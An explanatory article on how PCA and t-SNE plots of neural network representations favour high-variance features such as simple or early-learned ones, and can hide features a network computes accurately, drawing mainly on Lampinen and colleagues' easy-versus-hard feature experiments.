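# Why two-dimensional plots of neural network representations show simple features and hide others

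## What a plot of a network's representations shows

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each made up of many simple units. For each input, every unit in a layer produces a number, called its activation. The list of a layer's activations is the network's representation of the input at that layer. A layer of 64 units gives 64 numbers, which define a point in a 64-dimensional space. People can't see a space with that many dimensions, so researchers who want to know what a network has learned often reduce the representations of many inputs to two or three numbers each and draw them as a scatterplot. Inputs with similar representations tend to land close together, and researchers use the resulting clumps as a picture of the distinctions the network has learned to make.

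A two-dimensional plot shows only some of a network's features. A feature is a property of the input that the network computes, such as the colour of an object or whether a sum is odd. It appears in the plot only if it affects the positions of the points in a way that is still visible after the representations are reduced to two dimensions. Simple features and features that the network learned early in training often appear. Others can be missing even though the network computes them just as accurately.

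### Making the plot

To make such a plot, a researcher picks a layer, runs many inputs through the network, and saves one vector from that layer for each input. Language models compute a separate vector for every token (a word or a piece of one), so the researcher must also pick a position in the text. A projection method, most often principal component analysis (PCA) or t-SNE, then converts each vector into two or three coordinates. Finally, the researcher colours each point by a known label, such as whether the sentence was true or false. Neither PCA nor t-SNE uses the labels to place the points, which is why separate clumps of colour look so persuasive.

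In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) plotted representations of simple factual statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]" from LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta. They first ran experiments to find which internal states affected the model's true-or-false answers, then took the layer 15 vector over the punctuation mark that ends each sentence. They subtracted the mean from the vectors, applied PCA and kept two dimensions. In the resulting plot, true statements separated from false ones. When they took the vector one token earlier, over the last word, the plot sometimes changed completely, with statements ending in "China" clustering together whether or not they were true.

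The choice of layer can matter as much. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), the researchers injected each of 100 concepts into a model's processing at each of ten positions and recorded the model's internal state at the final token of the prompt. Averaging over 30 repetitions gave 1,000 points per layer, which they projected onto three dimensions and coloured by injection position. In all three models tested, the points largely overlapped at one layer and formed ten separate clusters at the next. They fitted a separate projection for each layer, so an axis in one panel need not correspond to the same axis in another.

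The first component in PCA is the direction along which the data have the most variance, the usual measure of spread. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variance as it can while staying at right angles to the earlier ones. The plot shows only the first two or three components, and how much this loses depends on the data. *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes*, which applies PCA to genetic data, describes it as not unusual for the first two components to capture over 95% of the variance. The share can be much lower for text. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) examined embeddings, the vectors that a model computes to represent pieces of text, for 9,000 answers written by language models. Two components captured between 25% and 41% of the variance, depending on the topic and the embedding model, and it took 60 to 110 components to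 reach 90%.

t-SNE does without directions. The method, which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced, starts from a measure of how near each point is to every other in the original space. It then shifts the points around on the page until close neighbours in the original space are, as far as possible, close neighbours on the page. A setting called perplexity fixes roughly how many neighbours count for each point, with typical values between 5 and 50. Its inventors drew the contrast with PCA in terms of priorities: linear methods concentrate on keeping dissimilar points far apart, while t-SNE concentrates on keeping similar points together. The price is that the axes mean nothing in themselves, and the gap between two distant clumps is a poor guide to how far apart they were to begin with.

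### Reading the clusters

When the colours separate cleanly, people naturally conclude that the network distinguishes the two classes at that layer. They often also assume that this distinction is one of the main things the network has learned. Marks and Tegmark read their plots as a sign that larger models represent increasingly abstract properties, perhaps including truth. They also trained classifiers on the vectors, tested whether the classifiers worked on other kinds of statement, and altered the model's internal states to see whether its answers changed.

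*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that practitioners commonly interpret the distance between clusters in projections that do not preserve it, and warns that the clusters they find may not exist in the original space. Repeating the projection only partly guards against such mistakes. t-SNE and similar methods involve chance, and according to *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026), the clusters in some datasets change from one run to the next, while other datasets yield a very stable picture that is fitted to noise. Readers can also miscount the clusters. The work on the 9,000 answers re-examined an earlier claim that such answers fall into two clusters, and its plots showed visibly more than two for every topic.

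These mistakes all come from reading too much into a plot. The opposite mistake is to conclude that the network lacks a feature because the plot shows no split. This is harder to catch because the plot doesn't show what the projection dropped.

A two-dimensional plot of a higher-dimensional representation inevitably loses some information. A 64-dimensional space has room for 64 directions at right angles to one another, so in principle 64 independent features could each shift the representation along a direction of their own. A two-dimensional PCA plot keeps only two directions. If a feature acts only along one of the other 62, two inputs that differ only in that feature land on the same point, and changing the colours does not separate them.

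One can tilt the plane so that several features each affect where points fall in it, but those features then share two axes. Six independent yes-or-no features produce 64 combinations, and 64 clusters with any scatter soon overlap. Nonlinear methods have the same problem. Van der Maaten and Hinton give the example of 11 points in ten dimensions, each equally far from all the others. On a flat map, at most three points can be equally far from one another.

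A two-dimensional projection has to leave something out, and what it leaves out depends on the method. PCA leaves out the features that account for the least variance. Checking a plot for omissions would require a full list of the features the network computes, and nobody has one for a network trained on real data.

### A network with two known features

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, got round this difficulty by fixing the list in advance. The three researchers, all at Google DeepMind, generated artificial data, chose the features themselves, and trained networks to compute them. (They call the resulting plots "feature visualization", a term that also names the synthesis of images that excite a chosen neuron, as in *Feature Visualization* (2017), which is not meant here.)

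The basic network is a multilayer perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network. Each unit takes a weighted sum of all the activations in the previous layer and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. The network has four hidden layers between the input and output, with 256, 128, 64 and 64 units. It takes a string of zeros and ones as input and has two separate outputs, one for each of two features.

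The easy feature is the value of one digit, so the network can read it linearly from the input. The hard feature is 1 if the sum of four other digits is odd and 0 if it is even. The remaining digits are noise that the network has to learn to ignore.

The second feature is hard because changing any one of the four relevant digits always reverses the answer. For example, the digits 1011 sum to 3, which is odd, so the feature is 1. Changing the last digit gives 1010, which sums to 2, so the feature is 0. No single digit, nor even three of them together, therefore gives any hint of whether the sum is odd.

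A weighted sum of the digits therefore cannot separate the even strings from the odd ones. If the last two digits are fixed at 0, the string is even when the first two are 00 or 11 and odd when they are 01 or 10. When these four pairs are plotted as the corners of a square, the even pairs lie at the ends of one diagonal and the odd pairs at the ends of the other. A straight line with both even corners on one side also has the center of the square on that side, because the center lies between them. The same is true of the odd corners, so no straight line can have the even corners on one side and the odd corners on the other. The network needs its nonlinear layers to separate them. Lampinen and colleagues note that the feature is also hard by other measures, including the number of training updates and the amount of data a network needs to learn it.

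The network was trained on 4,096 examples and tested on strings it had not met in training. By the end, its accuracy was 100% on both features. The paper's main text gives the string length as 32 binary inputs, but the appendix gives 64. Either way, the network cannot have reached this accuracy by memorising, because even 32 binary inputs allow more than four billion strings, and the training set covered at most about one in a million of them.

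Several design choices make the two features comparable. Each has the value 1 in half of the examples. They are statistically independent, so the network cannot use one to predict the other. In the main experiments, the researchers copied the easy digit into four input positions to match the four digits that determine the hard feature. Using a single copy gave qualitatively similar results.

The separate outputs matter most, because the network needs a different feature to compute each one, and neglecting either feature would immediately produce wrong answers. Lampinen and colleagues point out that in much of the earlier research on this subject, several features all helped to predict the same label. A network in that case can rely on one feature and neglect another with little loss of accuracy, so it is not very surprising if the neglected feature is only weakly represented.

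Lampinen and colleagues treat the two features as playing the same role because, once the network has computed their values, each value contributes directly to one output. They accept that one could reasonably say the roles differ, since one feature takes much more computation than the other. In their view, this depends on where one draws the line between what a system computes and how it computes it.

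For this reason they look at the last hidden layer, which has 64 units and comes immediately before the outputs. In *Representation biases*, a later discussion of the same experiments, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) stress that the final step from this layer is a linear classification for both features. Any nonlinear computation the hard feature requires is therefore complete by this point. Perfect test accuracy then means that some flat boundary through the 64-dimensional space separates every test string with an odd sum from every test string with an even sum. A second flat boundary does the same for the easy feature.

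The 2025 paper notes that because the network has only two outputs, all but two of the dimensions in this layer must be irrelevant to its behaviour. A plot with those two dimensions as its axes would therefore show everything that affects the outputs. But PCA and t-SNE use only the positions of the points, not the outputs, so they have no way to identify those dimensions. Even if the network computes both features perfectly, one of them may not appear in the plot.

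## Measuring how much of the representation each feature takes up

How visible a feature is in a plot depends largely on how far the representation moves when the feature changes. Lampinen and colleagues measure this as the variance explained by the feature, which is the fraction of the representation's total variance that one can predict from the feature's value alone. A feature that explains a large share is salient. Salience describes the spread of the points, so a salient feature need not be important to the output.

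Variance explained measures how well the representation can be predicted from the feature. Researchers more often use a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained to predict the feature from the representation. A probe can be right every time even if the feature explains very little of the variance, as long as the feature moves the points consistently.

### Calculating the share

The calculation uses two sets of inputs that played no part in training the network. The researcher records the representation of each input at the chosen layer and subtracts the average representation. On the first set, called the validation set, a linear regression finds the best prediction of every unit's activation from the feature's value. The researcher then applies the same predictions to the second set, called the test set, and compares the remaining error with the total variance:

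R² = 1 − (mean of ‖W f(I) − φ(I)‖²) / (mean of ‖φ(I)‖²)

Here I is an input, and both means run over all the inputs in the test set. φ(I) is the representation of I, measured from the average representation. In the basic network it is a list of 64 numbers. f(I) is the feature's value for that input, also measured from its average. W is the list of 64 regression coefficients from the validation set, one for each unit. The double bars with the small 2 stand for squared length, which is the sum of the squares of the 64 numbers. (The paper's printed formula averages the ratio itself, but its text describes the denominator as the total variance across all inputs, as here.)

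An R² of 1 means that the feature's value completely determines the representation, and an R² of 0 means that knowing the value doesn't help predict it. R² can fall below zero because the coefficients come from one set of inputs and the errors from another. If a pattern in the first set doesn't hold in the second, the predictions can be worse than using the average.

For a yes-or-no feature, the regression has a simple interpretation. Its best guess for any input is the mean representation of all inputs with the same value. The mean when the feature is present minus the mean when it is absent is the feature's difference vector. If a fraction p of the inputs have the feature, and the difference vector has length d, then apart from sampling error

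R² = p(1 − p)d² / total variance.

Variance explained therefore grows with the square of the distance between the centres of the two classes. A feature that moves the representation twice as far as another, and is equally common, explains four times as much variance.

In their 2025 discussion, Lampinen and colleagues report that the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance in the basic network's last hidden layer and the hard feature only around 5%. The network has learned both perfectly. A tenfold difference in variance means that the difference vector for the easy feature is only about three times as long as the one for the hard feature. The output unit for the hard feature can compensate for its shorter vector with larger weights. Its accuracy depends on whether the representations of odd and even sums overlap along the direction of its weights, which they don't in this network.

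The same imbalance appears in individual units. More of the 64 units respond to the easy feature than to the hard one, and even those that carry information about the hard feature tend to vary more with the easy one.

### How the gap develops during training

Before training, when the network's weights are still random, a linear classifier can already recover the easy feature from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy. Once training begins, the network reaches 100% accuracy on the easy feature almost immediately but takes far longer to learn the hard one.

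Lampinen and colleagues found that the variance explained by the easy feature kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially when performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. One might have expected it to level off, or perhaps to shrink as the hard feature took up more of the representation. The researchers divided the variance at every stage by the total at the end of training, so the curves show absolute growth rather than changes in the feature's share of a total that was itself changing.

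Lampinen and colleagues also followed each unit through a single training run. The units that ended up varying most with the hard feature were the ones that had varied most with the easy feature at the start. As the network learned the hard feature, these units came to vary more with the easy one too. The researchers describe this as a cooperative pressure between the features, but the experiment does not establish how it works.

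Networks with four features showed similar effects. Adding linear features reduced the variance explained by the others, and adding hard features tended to increase the variance explained by the simpler ones. These results are less clear than those for two features because the training sets were small and the networks learned the hardest feature reliably only when the other three were linear.

An earlier study by two of the same researchers, *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020), had already pointed to the imbalance, though it did not measure each feature's share of the variance. They trained networks on strings of 32 binary digits, with an easy feature in the first half and a hard, nonlinear one in the second. For each network, they measured how different its representations were for every pair of inputs, then compared these lists of differences between networks.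 Networks that had learned to output both features closely resembled networks trained on a label that the easy feature predicted perfectly. The easy feature seemed to dominate the representation even when the hard one was present, but the comparison could not show why.

### The effect of learning order

The easy feature is simpler and the network also learns it earlier, so the basic experiment cannot separate the effects of simplicity and learning order. In some runs, Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained the network on the hard feature alone until it had fully learned it, then added the easy one.

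This narrowed the gap but did not close it. The hard feature explained more variance at first, but once the network began to learn the easy feature, the easy feature quickly overtook it. Training on the easy feature first made little difference, which makes sense because the network learns that feature first anyway.

Learning order matters outside such experiments because networks generally seem to learn simple patterns first. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on how networks change during training, reviews evidence that they first learn differences between class averages, then correlations between pairs of variables, and only later more complex statistics. Early in training, language models' predictions track the frequencies of single words, then of pairs and triples. The hard feature in the basic experiment is an extreme case of a complex pattern because it depends on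 four digits at once.

The same paper points out that the preference may actually be for common patterns, because simple patterns may also be more common, either in nature or in the data that people collect. Lampinen and colleagues avoided this problem in the main experiment by making both features equally common.

### Several ways to compute a nonlinear feature

Another part of the gap arises because a network can compute the same nonlinear feature in several ways, which produce different representations. The standard example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs, X and Y, is 1. One solution uses a unit for "X or Y" and a unit for "X and Y", and outputs 1 when the first is on and the second is off. Another uses a unit for "X but not Y" and a unit for "Y but not X", and outputs 1 when either is on.

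| X | Y | XOR | First solution: (X or Y, X and Y) | Second solution: (X but not Y, Y but not X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

An output unit can read XOR linearly from the two units by subtracting the second from the first in one solution and adding them in the other. But the first solution gives 01 and 10 the same representation and keeps 00 and 11 apart, while the second does the reverse. Each discards a distinction that the other keeps, so no transformation can convert one into the other. Hermann and Lampinen used these two solutions to show that networks computing the same function can even have negatively correlated patterns of differences between inputs.

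The table also shows why XOR accounts for a small share of the variance. If the four inputs are equally common, each of the two units has a variance of 3/16, so the total is 3/8. In both solutions, the difference vector for XOR has a squared length of 1/2, so XOR accounts for a variance of 1/8, a third of the total. The other two thirds come from by-products that cancel when the output unit combines the two activations, such as the distance between 00 and 11 in the first solution. So even a layer that computes only XOR can get most of its variance from sources other than XOR. A unit that copies one digit has no such by-products, so the digit explains all of its variance.

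A larger network can mix several solutions, which spreads the variance over more dimensions. To capture all of these solutions, Lampinen and colleagues replaced the feature's value in the regression with a label for the exact pattern of the relevant digits. Four digits have 16 patterns, so the regression predicts 16 mean representations instead of two. The regression then accounts for any function of those four digits, however the network represents it, as long as the network does not mix in irrelevant digits. In the XOR example, a regression on the four patterns would explain all the variance in both solutions.

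When the network trained on both features together, a large gap remained even with this more generous measure. When it trained on the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature's digits explained slightly more variance than the easy feature. The researchers conclude that learning order and the variety of solutions together cause the gap.

The regression on the 16 patterns may, however, overstate the hard feature's share. In an untrained network, the patterns already explained more variance than the easy feature, although the network could not yet distinguish odd sums from even ones. Some of the variance they explain after training may also be unrelated to computing the sum, so the result is best read as an upper estimate.

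### Prevalence, output classes and position

Features of equal difficulty can also take up different shares of the representation if one is rarer than the other. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two easy and two hard features. In each pair, one feature was present in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%. The networks reached perfect accuracy on all four, but the rare features tended to explain less variance than common features of the same difficulty.

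The paper's explanation is that common features in effect receive more updates during training, so the network learns them earlier. Part of the difference also follows from the definition of variance. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a feature present in half the inputs and 0.09 for one present in a tenth. If their difference vectors were the same length, the rare feature would explain only 36% as much variance as the common one. A plot also depends on which inputs the researcher includes, and a feature that few of them have will contribute little to the spread.

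The number of values a feature can take also affects how much of the representation it takes up. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with transformers, the type of network behind most language models, which they trained to answer questions about artificially generated English sentences. An encoder processed each sentence, and a decoder produced the answers one at a time. In the decoder's last layer, the identity of a noun explained much more variance than whether the noun was singular or plural. The sentence's emotional tone, which had three possible values, explained more than its tense, which had two. Each possible answer needs its own output, so the network has to separate its representations in more ways for a feature with many values.

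An answer's position also had its own effect on how much variance a feature explained. In another task, transformers read 40 letters and gave eight yes-or-no answers about separate parts of the string, such as whether one part began with a particular sequence. The researchers trained them on 128 datasets with the answers in random order. Features that the transformer reported earlier generally explained more variance in the decoder's last layer, but the order made little difference in the encoder. The researchers measured each feature at the point where the decoder reported it, so these shares of variance describe different sets of vectors rather than one shared set. This is another reason to be careful about which token to use when plotting a language model's representations.

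### Exceptions to the simplicity pattern

The easy feature takes up more of the representation in a multilayer perceptron, even after many changes to the network. Width has little effect, and deeper networks or smaller initial weights widen the gap between the easy and hard features. But other kinds of network, and some training methods, can reverse the gap.

The clearest reversal comes from image recognition. Lampinen and colleagues made images of single objects in ten colours, ten textures and ten shapes, and trained networks to report all three. The networks learned colour most easily, since a single pixel of the object can be enough to identify it, and shape most slowly. In ordinary convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, colour explained the most variance. In ResNets, which are convolutional networks with extra connections that let information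 skip layers, colour explained the most variance briefly at the start of training, but shape soon overtook it.

The researchers suggest that skip connections may favour features that require combining information over a large area. Their results with transformers partly fit this idea. In a task with strings of nested brackets, the maximum nesting depth explained the most variance in the encoder, but a much simpler feature, the type of the first bracket, dominated the decoder's last layer. However, adding skip connections to multilayer perceptrons did not produce a similar shift.

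The ResNets' preference for shape also depended on details of the task. It became weaker when the networks had to make only two-way distinctions about colour, texture and shape. When the images also contained two other objects that the network had to ignore, colour and texture explained more variance than shape.

Another exception involves dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Its effect depends on the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the network's weights. The main experiments used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic rule. The easy feature had a much larger share with every optimiser tested when dropout was not used. Adding dropout left this gap in place under SGD, but at moderate or high dropout rates the gap disappeared or reversed with Adam and most of the other common optimisers.

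The reversal appeared only at convergence, when further training no longer changed the result much. Earlier in training, when the networks were already 90–95% accurate on the hard feature, the easy feature still dominated. Transformers trained on the letter task kept their usual pattern even at convergence. Lampinen and colleagues therefore expect large models, which people seldom train to convergence, to behave more like the networks did at the earlier stage. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it on large models. In their 2025 discussion, they write that the biases generally persist under dropout, but they do not mention how strongly the result depended on the optimiser.

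*The Rich and the Simple* (2025) provides independent evidence that Adam is less biased towards simple solutions than basic gradient descent. It compared the two on an artificial classification task with small two-layer networks. Gradient descent produced a straight boundary between the classes, while Adam produced a curved one that was closer to the best possible. However, the paper studied which boundary a network learns for a single label, not how a network divides variance between two features it has to compute. Adam's weaker bias towards simple solutions also cannot explain the reversal alone, since the usual gap remained when networks were trained with Adam but without dropout.

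The experiments show that plots favour features with high variance, and that simplicity is one common cause of high variance. PCA favours these features directly because it orders its components by variance. A plot of a ResNet's representations could well show shape and hide colour, even though colour is simpler.

### Dividing variance among correlated features

All these measurements rely on statistically independent features, whose shares of the variance do not overlap and can be added up. Features in real data are often correlated, so measuring them one at a time counts some of the variance twice. A feature can appear to explain a lot of variance only because it tends to occur with another feature that the network does represent.

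Three regressions, one on each feature alone and one on both together, can separate the variance that two features share from the variance unique to each. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) does this for networks that control robots, with the scene and the target object as the two features. The variance unique to the scene is the R² for both features minus the R² for the target alone, and the variance unique to the target is the R² for both minus the R² for the scene alone. The shared variance is the sum of the two separate R² values minus the R² for both.

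Suppose that colour alone explains 40% of the variance, shape alone explains 30%, and both together explain 50%. Then 20% is unique to colour, 10% is unique to shape, 20% is shared, and 50% remains unexplained. The shared part can be negative, for example when two features usually occur together but push the representation in opposite directions. Each feature then partly masks the other until the regression includes both.

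The regressions cannot show which feature the shared 20% belongs to. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule to assign shared variance. The method first finds the weighted combination of features and the weighted combination of units that vary together most strongly. It then adds the features to a regression one by one, starting with the one with the largest weight, and credits each only with the additional variance it explains. It removes these combinations from the data, repeats the process on what is left, and adds up the credits for each feature. It also reports the variance that none of the features explains.

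Rane and colleagues tested the method on artificial images for which they knew how much each feature affected the network. Some features did not affect the network but were correlated with features that did. As that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the variance that a separate regression attributed to the irrelevant features rose by a factor of 8 to 16. With the new method, it rose by a factor of at most 1.2.

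They also applied it to a network that diagnosed skin cancer from photographs. They added the outline of a microscope lens to a varying share of the melanoma images in the test data. The outline never appeared in the training images, so the network could not have learned to rely on it. Even when the outline's correlation with melanoma reached 0.94, the method assigned it less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers. The score from linear probes rose to as much as 12%.

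The rule is designed to avoid false alarms, but it can understate the share of variance that belongs to weak features. If an easy and a hard feature were correlated, the easy one would usually come first and receive all the variance they share, even if the network had computed both. The method also divides the variance only among the features the researcher supplies. A large unexplained share may mean that an important feature is missing from the list, or that the network represents a listed feature in a way that a linear regression cannot capture.

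Rane and colleagues first rescale every unit to have the same variance, whereas Lampinen and colleagues leave the units as they are. Rescaling reduces the influence of the most variable units, so a feature can have quite different shares under the two procedures. The shares help predict what a PCA plot will show only if the plot uses the same scaling.

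## Plotting the first principal components

PCA works from the covariance matrix of the representations. For a layer of 64 units, this matrix has 64 rows and 64 columns. The entry in row i and column j is the product of unit i's and unit j's deviations from their means on each input, averaged over all the inputs in the plot. The diagonal entries are the variances of single units, and they add up to the total variance. The other entries show which units tend to rise and fall together.

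We can use this table to calculate the variance along any direction in the space, not just along the axis of one unit. A direction is a list u of 64 weights whose squares add up to 1. The variance of the points along u is uᵀCu, where C is the covariance matrix. The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance.

The answer comes from the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions v that the matrix stretches without turning:

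Cv = λv

The stretching factor λ, the eigenvalue, is the variance of the points along v. A covariance matrix of this size has 64 eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and every other direction is a mixture of them. The variance along a mixture is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it can't exceed the largest eigenvalue. PC 1 is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, PC 2 has the second largest, and so on down to PC 64. In a plot of the first two components, each input's coordinates are the positions of its representation along PC 1 and PC 2.

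### The order of the features

Suppose that a network computes several independent yes-or-no features, and that each one simply shifts the representation by its difference vector. Measured from the average, the representation of an input is then

φ = (f₁ − p₁)δ₁ + (f₂ − p₂)δ₂ + … + noise

Here f₁ is 1 if the input has the first feature and 0 if it doesn't, p₁ is the fraction of inputs that have the feature, and δ₁ is the feature's difference vector. The noise represents everything else that varies. For simplicity, we assume it has the same variance σ² in every direction.

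Because the features are independent of one another and of the noise, the cross-products between them average to zero. The covariance matrix is then a sum with one term for each feature:

C = p₁(1 − p₁)δ₁δ₁ᵀ + p₂(1 − p₂)δ₂δ₂ᵀ + … + σ²I

The matrix δ₁δ₁ᵀ contains the product of every pair of entries in δ₁, and I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the difference vectors are also at right angles to one another, multiplying C by δ₁ makes the terms for all the other features vanish:

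Cδ₁ = (p₁(1 − p₁)d₁² + σ²)δ₁

where d₁ is the length of δ₁. The difference vector therefore points along an eigenvector. Its eigenvalue is the variance that the feature contributes, p(1 − p)d², plus the noise variance. The feature with the largest contribution takes PC 1, the next largest takes PC 2, and the directions left over contain only noise. Haas, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *SuperPCA*, start from the same structure with continuous signals in place of yes-or-no features, and their eigenvalues are likewise the strength of each signal plus the noise.

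When two difference vectors are not at right angles, the principal components do not line up with them exactly. If the vector for a hard feature points partly in the same direction as the vector for an easy one, the hard feature also moves points a little along PC 1. It may appear there as a small split inside each of the easy feature's clumps.

A feature with more than two values can occupy several components. Scrucca (2015) points out in *Dimension reduction for model-based clustering* that the means of G classes differ along at most G − 1 directions, so ten colours can spread over nine components. Suppose the ten colours are equally common and every pair of means is a distance d apart. Colour then contributes a variance of d²/20 along each of nine directions, or 0.45d² in total. A balanced yes-or-no feature with a difference vector of length d contributes only 0.25d², but all along one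 direction. A feature's total variance therefore does not always predict its place among the components, since the yes-or-no feature comes before colour even though colour explains more variance in total.

### An illustration with easy and hard features

In a hypothetical example, a layer has 64 dimensions, with a noise variance of 0.01 in each. Every feature is present in half of the inputs. The difference vector has length 6 for each easy feature and length 2 for the hard one, so each easy feature contributes a variance of 0.25 × 36 = 9 and the hard feature contributes 0.25 × 4 = 1. The noise adds 64 × 0.01 = 0.64 to the total variance.

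With one easy feature, the hard feature accounts for 9.4% of the total variance of 10.64. The easy feature lies along PC 1 and the hard feature along PC 2, so a two-dimensional plot shows both. The points form four tight clumps at the corners of a rectangle three times as long as it is wide.

With two easy features, the hard feature moves to PC 3. The plot again has four clumps, but they now correspond to the four combinations of the easy features, and each clump mixes odd and even sums. Along PC 3, the odd and even sums are 2 units apart and the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so a linear classifier given the whole representation would separate them without error. The plot hides this difference even though its two components hold 92% of the variance, which most people would take as a sign that little is missing.

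Each additional easy feature adds 9 to the total variance and moves the hard feature back one component, so with k easy features the hard feature is on PC k + 1. With four easy features, the hard feature accounts for 2.7% of the variance and the four components ahead of it account for 96%. A researcher who kept just enough components to reach 95%, a common kind of cutoff, would discard the hard feature.

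### Equally strong features

If the illustration has two or more easy features, every direction in the plane spanned by two of their difference vectors has the same variance, so any pair of perpendicular directions in that plane could serve as PC 1 and PC 2. Small chance differences in the choice of inputs determine which pair PCA returns.

In a sample of 1,000 inputs, two independent features will typically have a correlation of about 0.03 by chance. If the correlation is positive, the variance is largest along the diagonal between the two difference vectors, at 9.28, and falls to 8.74 along the other diagonal, so the principal components follow the diagonals instead of the difference vectors. On PC 1, inputs with both features lie at one end, inputs with neither lie at the other, and inputs with exactly one lie in the middle. A reader looking only at PC 1 would see three clumps and might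 mistake them for three values of a single feature.

The mixing does no harm in a plot of both components, because the four clumps still form a square, rotated to stand on one corner. Mixing becomes a problem when there are more tied features than axes. Four equally strong features put the clumps at the 16 corners of a four-dimensional cube, and the first two components show a tilted view of it. On average, each feature keeps only half of its squared length in that view, and corners that are far apart in the full space can land close together, so even an easy feature may not separate cleanly.

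The features do not have to be exactly equal for this to happen. Haas and colleagues simulated data with three signals, holding the strongest at 75 and the weakest at 25 and varying the middle one between them. With limited samples, PC 1 drifted quickly away from the direction of the strongest signal as the middle one approached it in strength, but the plane of the first two components still contained that direction with high accuracy. When two features have similar strengths, the plane they share is therefore more reliable than either axis, and it is a mistake to name an axis after one of them. The hard feature in the illustration is largely unaffected because its variance of 1 is well below the easy features' variance of 9.

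### The experiment with one to four easy features

Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to output the hard feature together with one to four easy features. They plotted the first six principal components of the last hidden layer, using colours for the values of the easy features and marker shapes for the values of the hard one.

| Easy features | Hard feature's share in the illustration | Hard feature's component in the illustration | Hard feature's component in the experiment |
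|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4% | PC 2 | PC 3 |
| 2 | 5.1% | PC 3 | PC 4 |
| 3 | 3.5% | PC 4 | PC 5 |
| 4 | 2.7% | PC 5 | PC 6 |

In the trained networks, as in the illustration, each added easy feature pushes the hard feature back by one component, but the hard feature always appears one component later than in the illustration. With a single easy feature, the first two components both cluster by that feature, so a standard two-dimensional plot shows no sign that the network computes anything else. Lampinen and colleagues call the use of two components somewhat surprising, since one would be enough, and they do not explain it.

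The illustration does not explain it either. A yes-or-no feature has two class means, and the difference between them lies along one line, so the variance on PC 2 must come from something other than the shift between the means. In the real network, it could come from the variance that the two features leave unexplained, which is as much as 45% by the figures that Lampinen and colleagues gave in 2025. In the illustration, the unexplained variance is only 6% and is spread evenly, so each direction gets about 0.1%. If the real network concentrates more than the hard feature's share of about 5% in some other direction, that direction will rank ahead of the hard feature.

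One possible explanation for the extra component is that some activity depends on the easy feature in combination with other digits, so inputs with the feature differ from inputs without it in both mean and spread. Nobody has tested this on these networks. Any explanation must also account for why there is only one extra component, no matter how many easy features the network learns.

Networks trained on real data may compute hundreds or thousands of features, and Lampinen and colleagues expect the easier ones to completely hide some complex but important ones in any typical plot. The arithmetic supports this as long as the easier features have more variance, which was not the case for colour in their ResNets.

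### Groups that separate on the last component

In the illustration, the noise is the same in every direction, so a direction with extra variance always reflects a feature. When the noise is uneven, as it usually is in real data, the leading components can miss the groups in the data. Chang (1983), in *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture of Two Multivariate Normal Distributions*, proved that there is no general justification for the then-common practice of reducing data to the components with the largest eigenvalues before looking for clusters. For a mixture of two bell-shaped groups, Chang derived how much of the distance between them any set of components contains, and showed that components with larger eigenvalues do not necessarily contain more of it.

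Chang's best-known example has 15 variables and two groups, with about a fifth of the points in the smaller group. Scrucca generated 300 points in the same way. A plot of the first two principal components showed no clusters, and seeing the groups required the first and last components.

We can calculate why from the recipe. The two group means are a little over two within-group standard deviations apart on PC 1 and about two and a half apart on PC 15, so the groups overlap on each component alone. But along one slanted direction in the plane of these components, each group has a standard deviation of only about 0.14, and the means are almost ten standard deviations apart. The groups are easy to separate because they are so narrow in that direction, which is also largely why PC 15 has the least variance of all the components.

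Scrucca also describes a simpler example from a textbook by McLachlan and Peel, in which two groups differ in only one variable while the other variables vary widely within each group. PCA did not show those groups either.

The odd-or-even feature disappears for the same reason. The easy feature takes both its values among strings with an odd sum and among strings with an even sum, so it only adds a large spread within each group. Chang's result is more general, because the spread can come from anything that varies, including by-products that have no effect on the network's outputs.

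Chang also studied how rescaling the variables changes the distribution of the separation among the components. In a neural network, giving every unit the same variance would make a feature more prominent in the first components if the units that carry it otherwise vary little. This would probably help less in the basic network, where even the units that carry information about the hard feature tend to vary more with the easy one.

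### The choice of inputs

Because p is the feature's frequency among the plotted inputs, two researchers who choose different inputs can get different plots from the same layer of the same network. In the illustration with one easy feature, PC 1 shows the easy feature as long as 36p(1 − p) is greater than 1. If fewer than about 2.9% of the inputs have the easy feature, PC 1 shows the hard feature instead, although nothing in the network has changed. If every input has the same value of the easy feature, that feature contributes no variance.

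More often, the sample makes rare features harder to see. A feature that only 1% of the inputs have needs a difference vector five times as long to contribute as much variance as one that half of them have. A plot of representations of ordinary text can therefore hide a feature that the network represents strongly but few of the sentences contain.

Lampinen and colleagues made some features rare both in the training data and in the inputs they used for measurement. Running the same trained networks on inputs in which each feature is present half the time would show how much of the rare features' lower share of variance comes from training alone.

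### The number of inputs

So far, C has been the covariance matrix for an unlimited supply of inputs. In practice, a researcher estimates it from a limited number n. If the layer has many units, noise with equal variance σ² in every direction will by chance appear to vary more in some directions than in others. When n and the number of units N are both large, the largest eigenvalue of pure noise is about σ²(1 + √(N/n))². With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 units, this is about nine times the true noise variance, so the first component may look important even when the data contain only noise.

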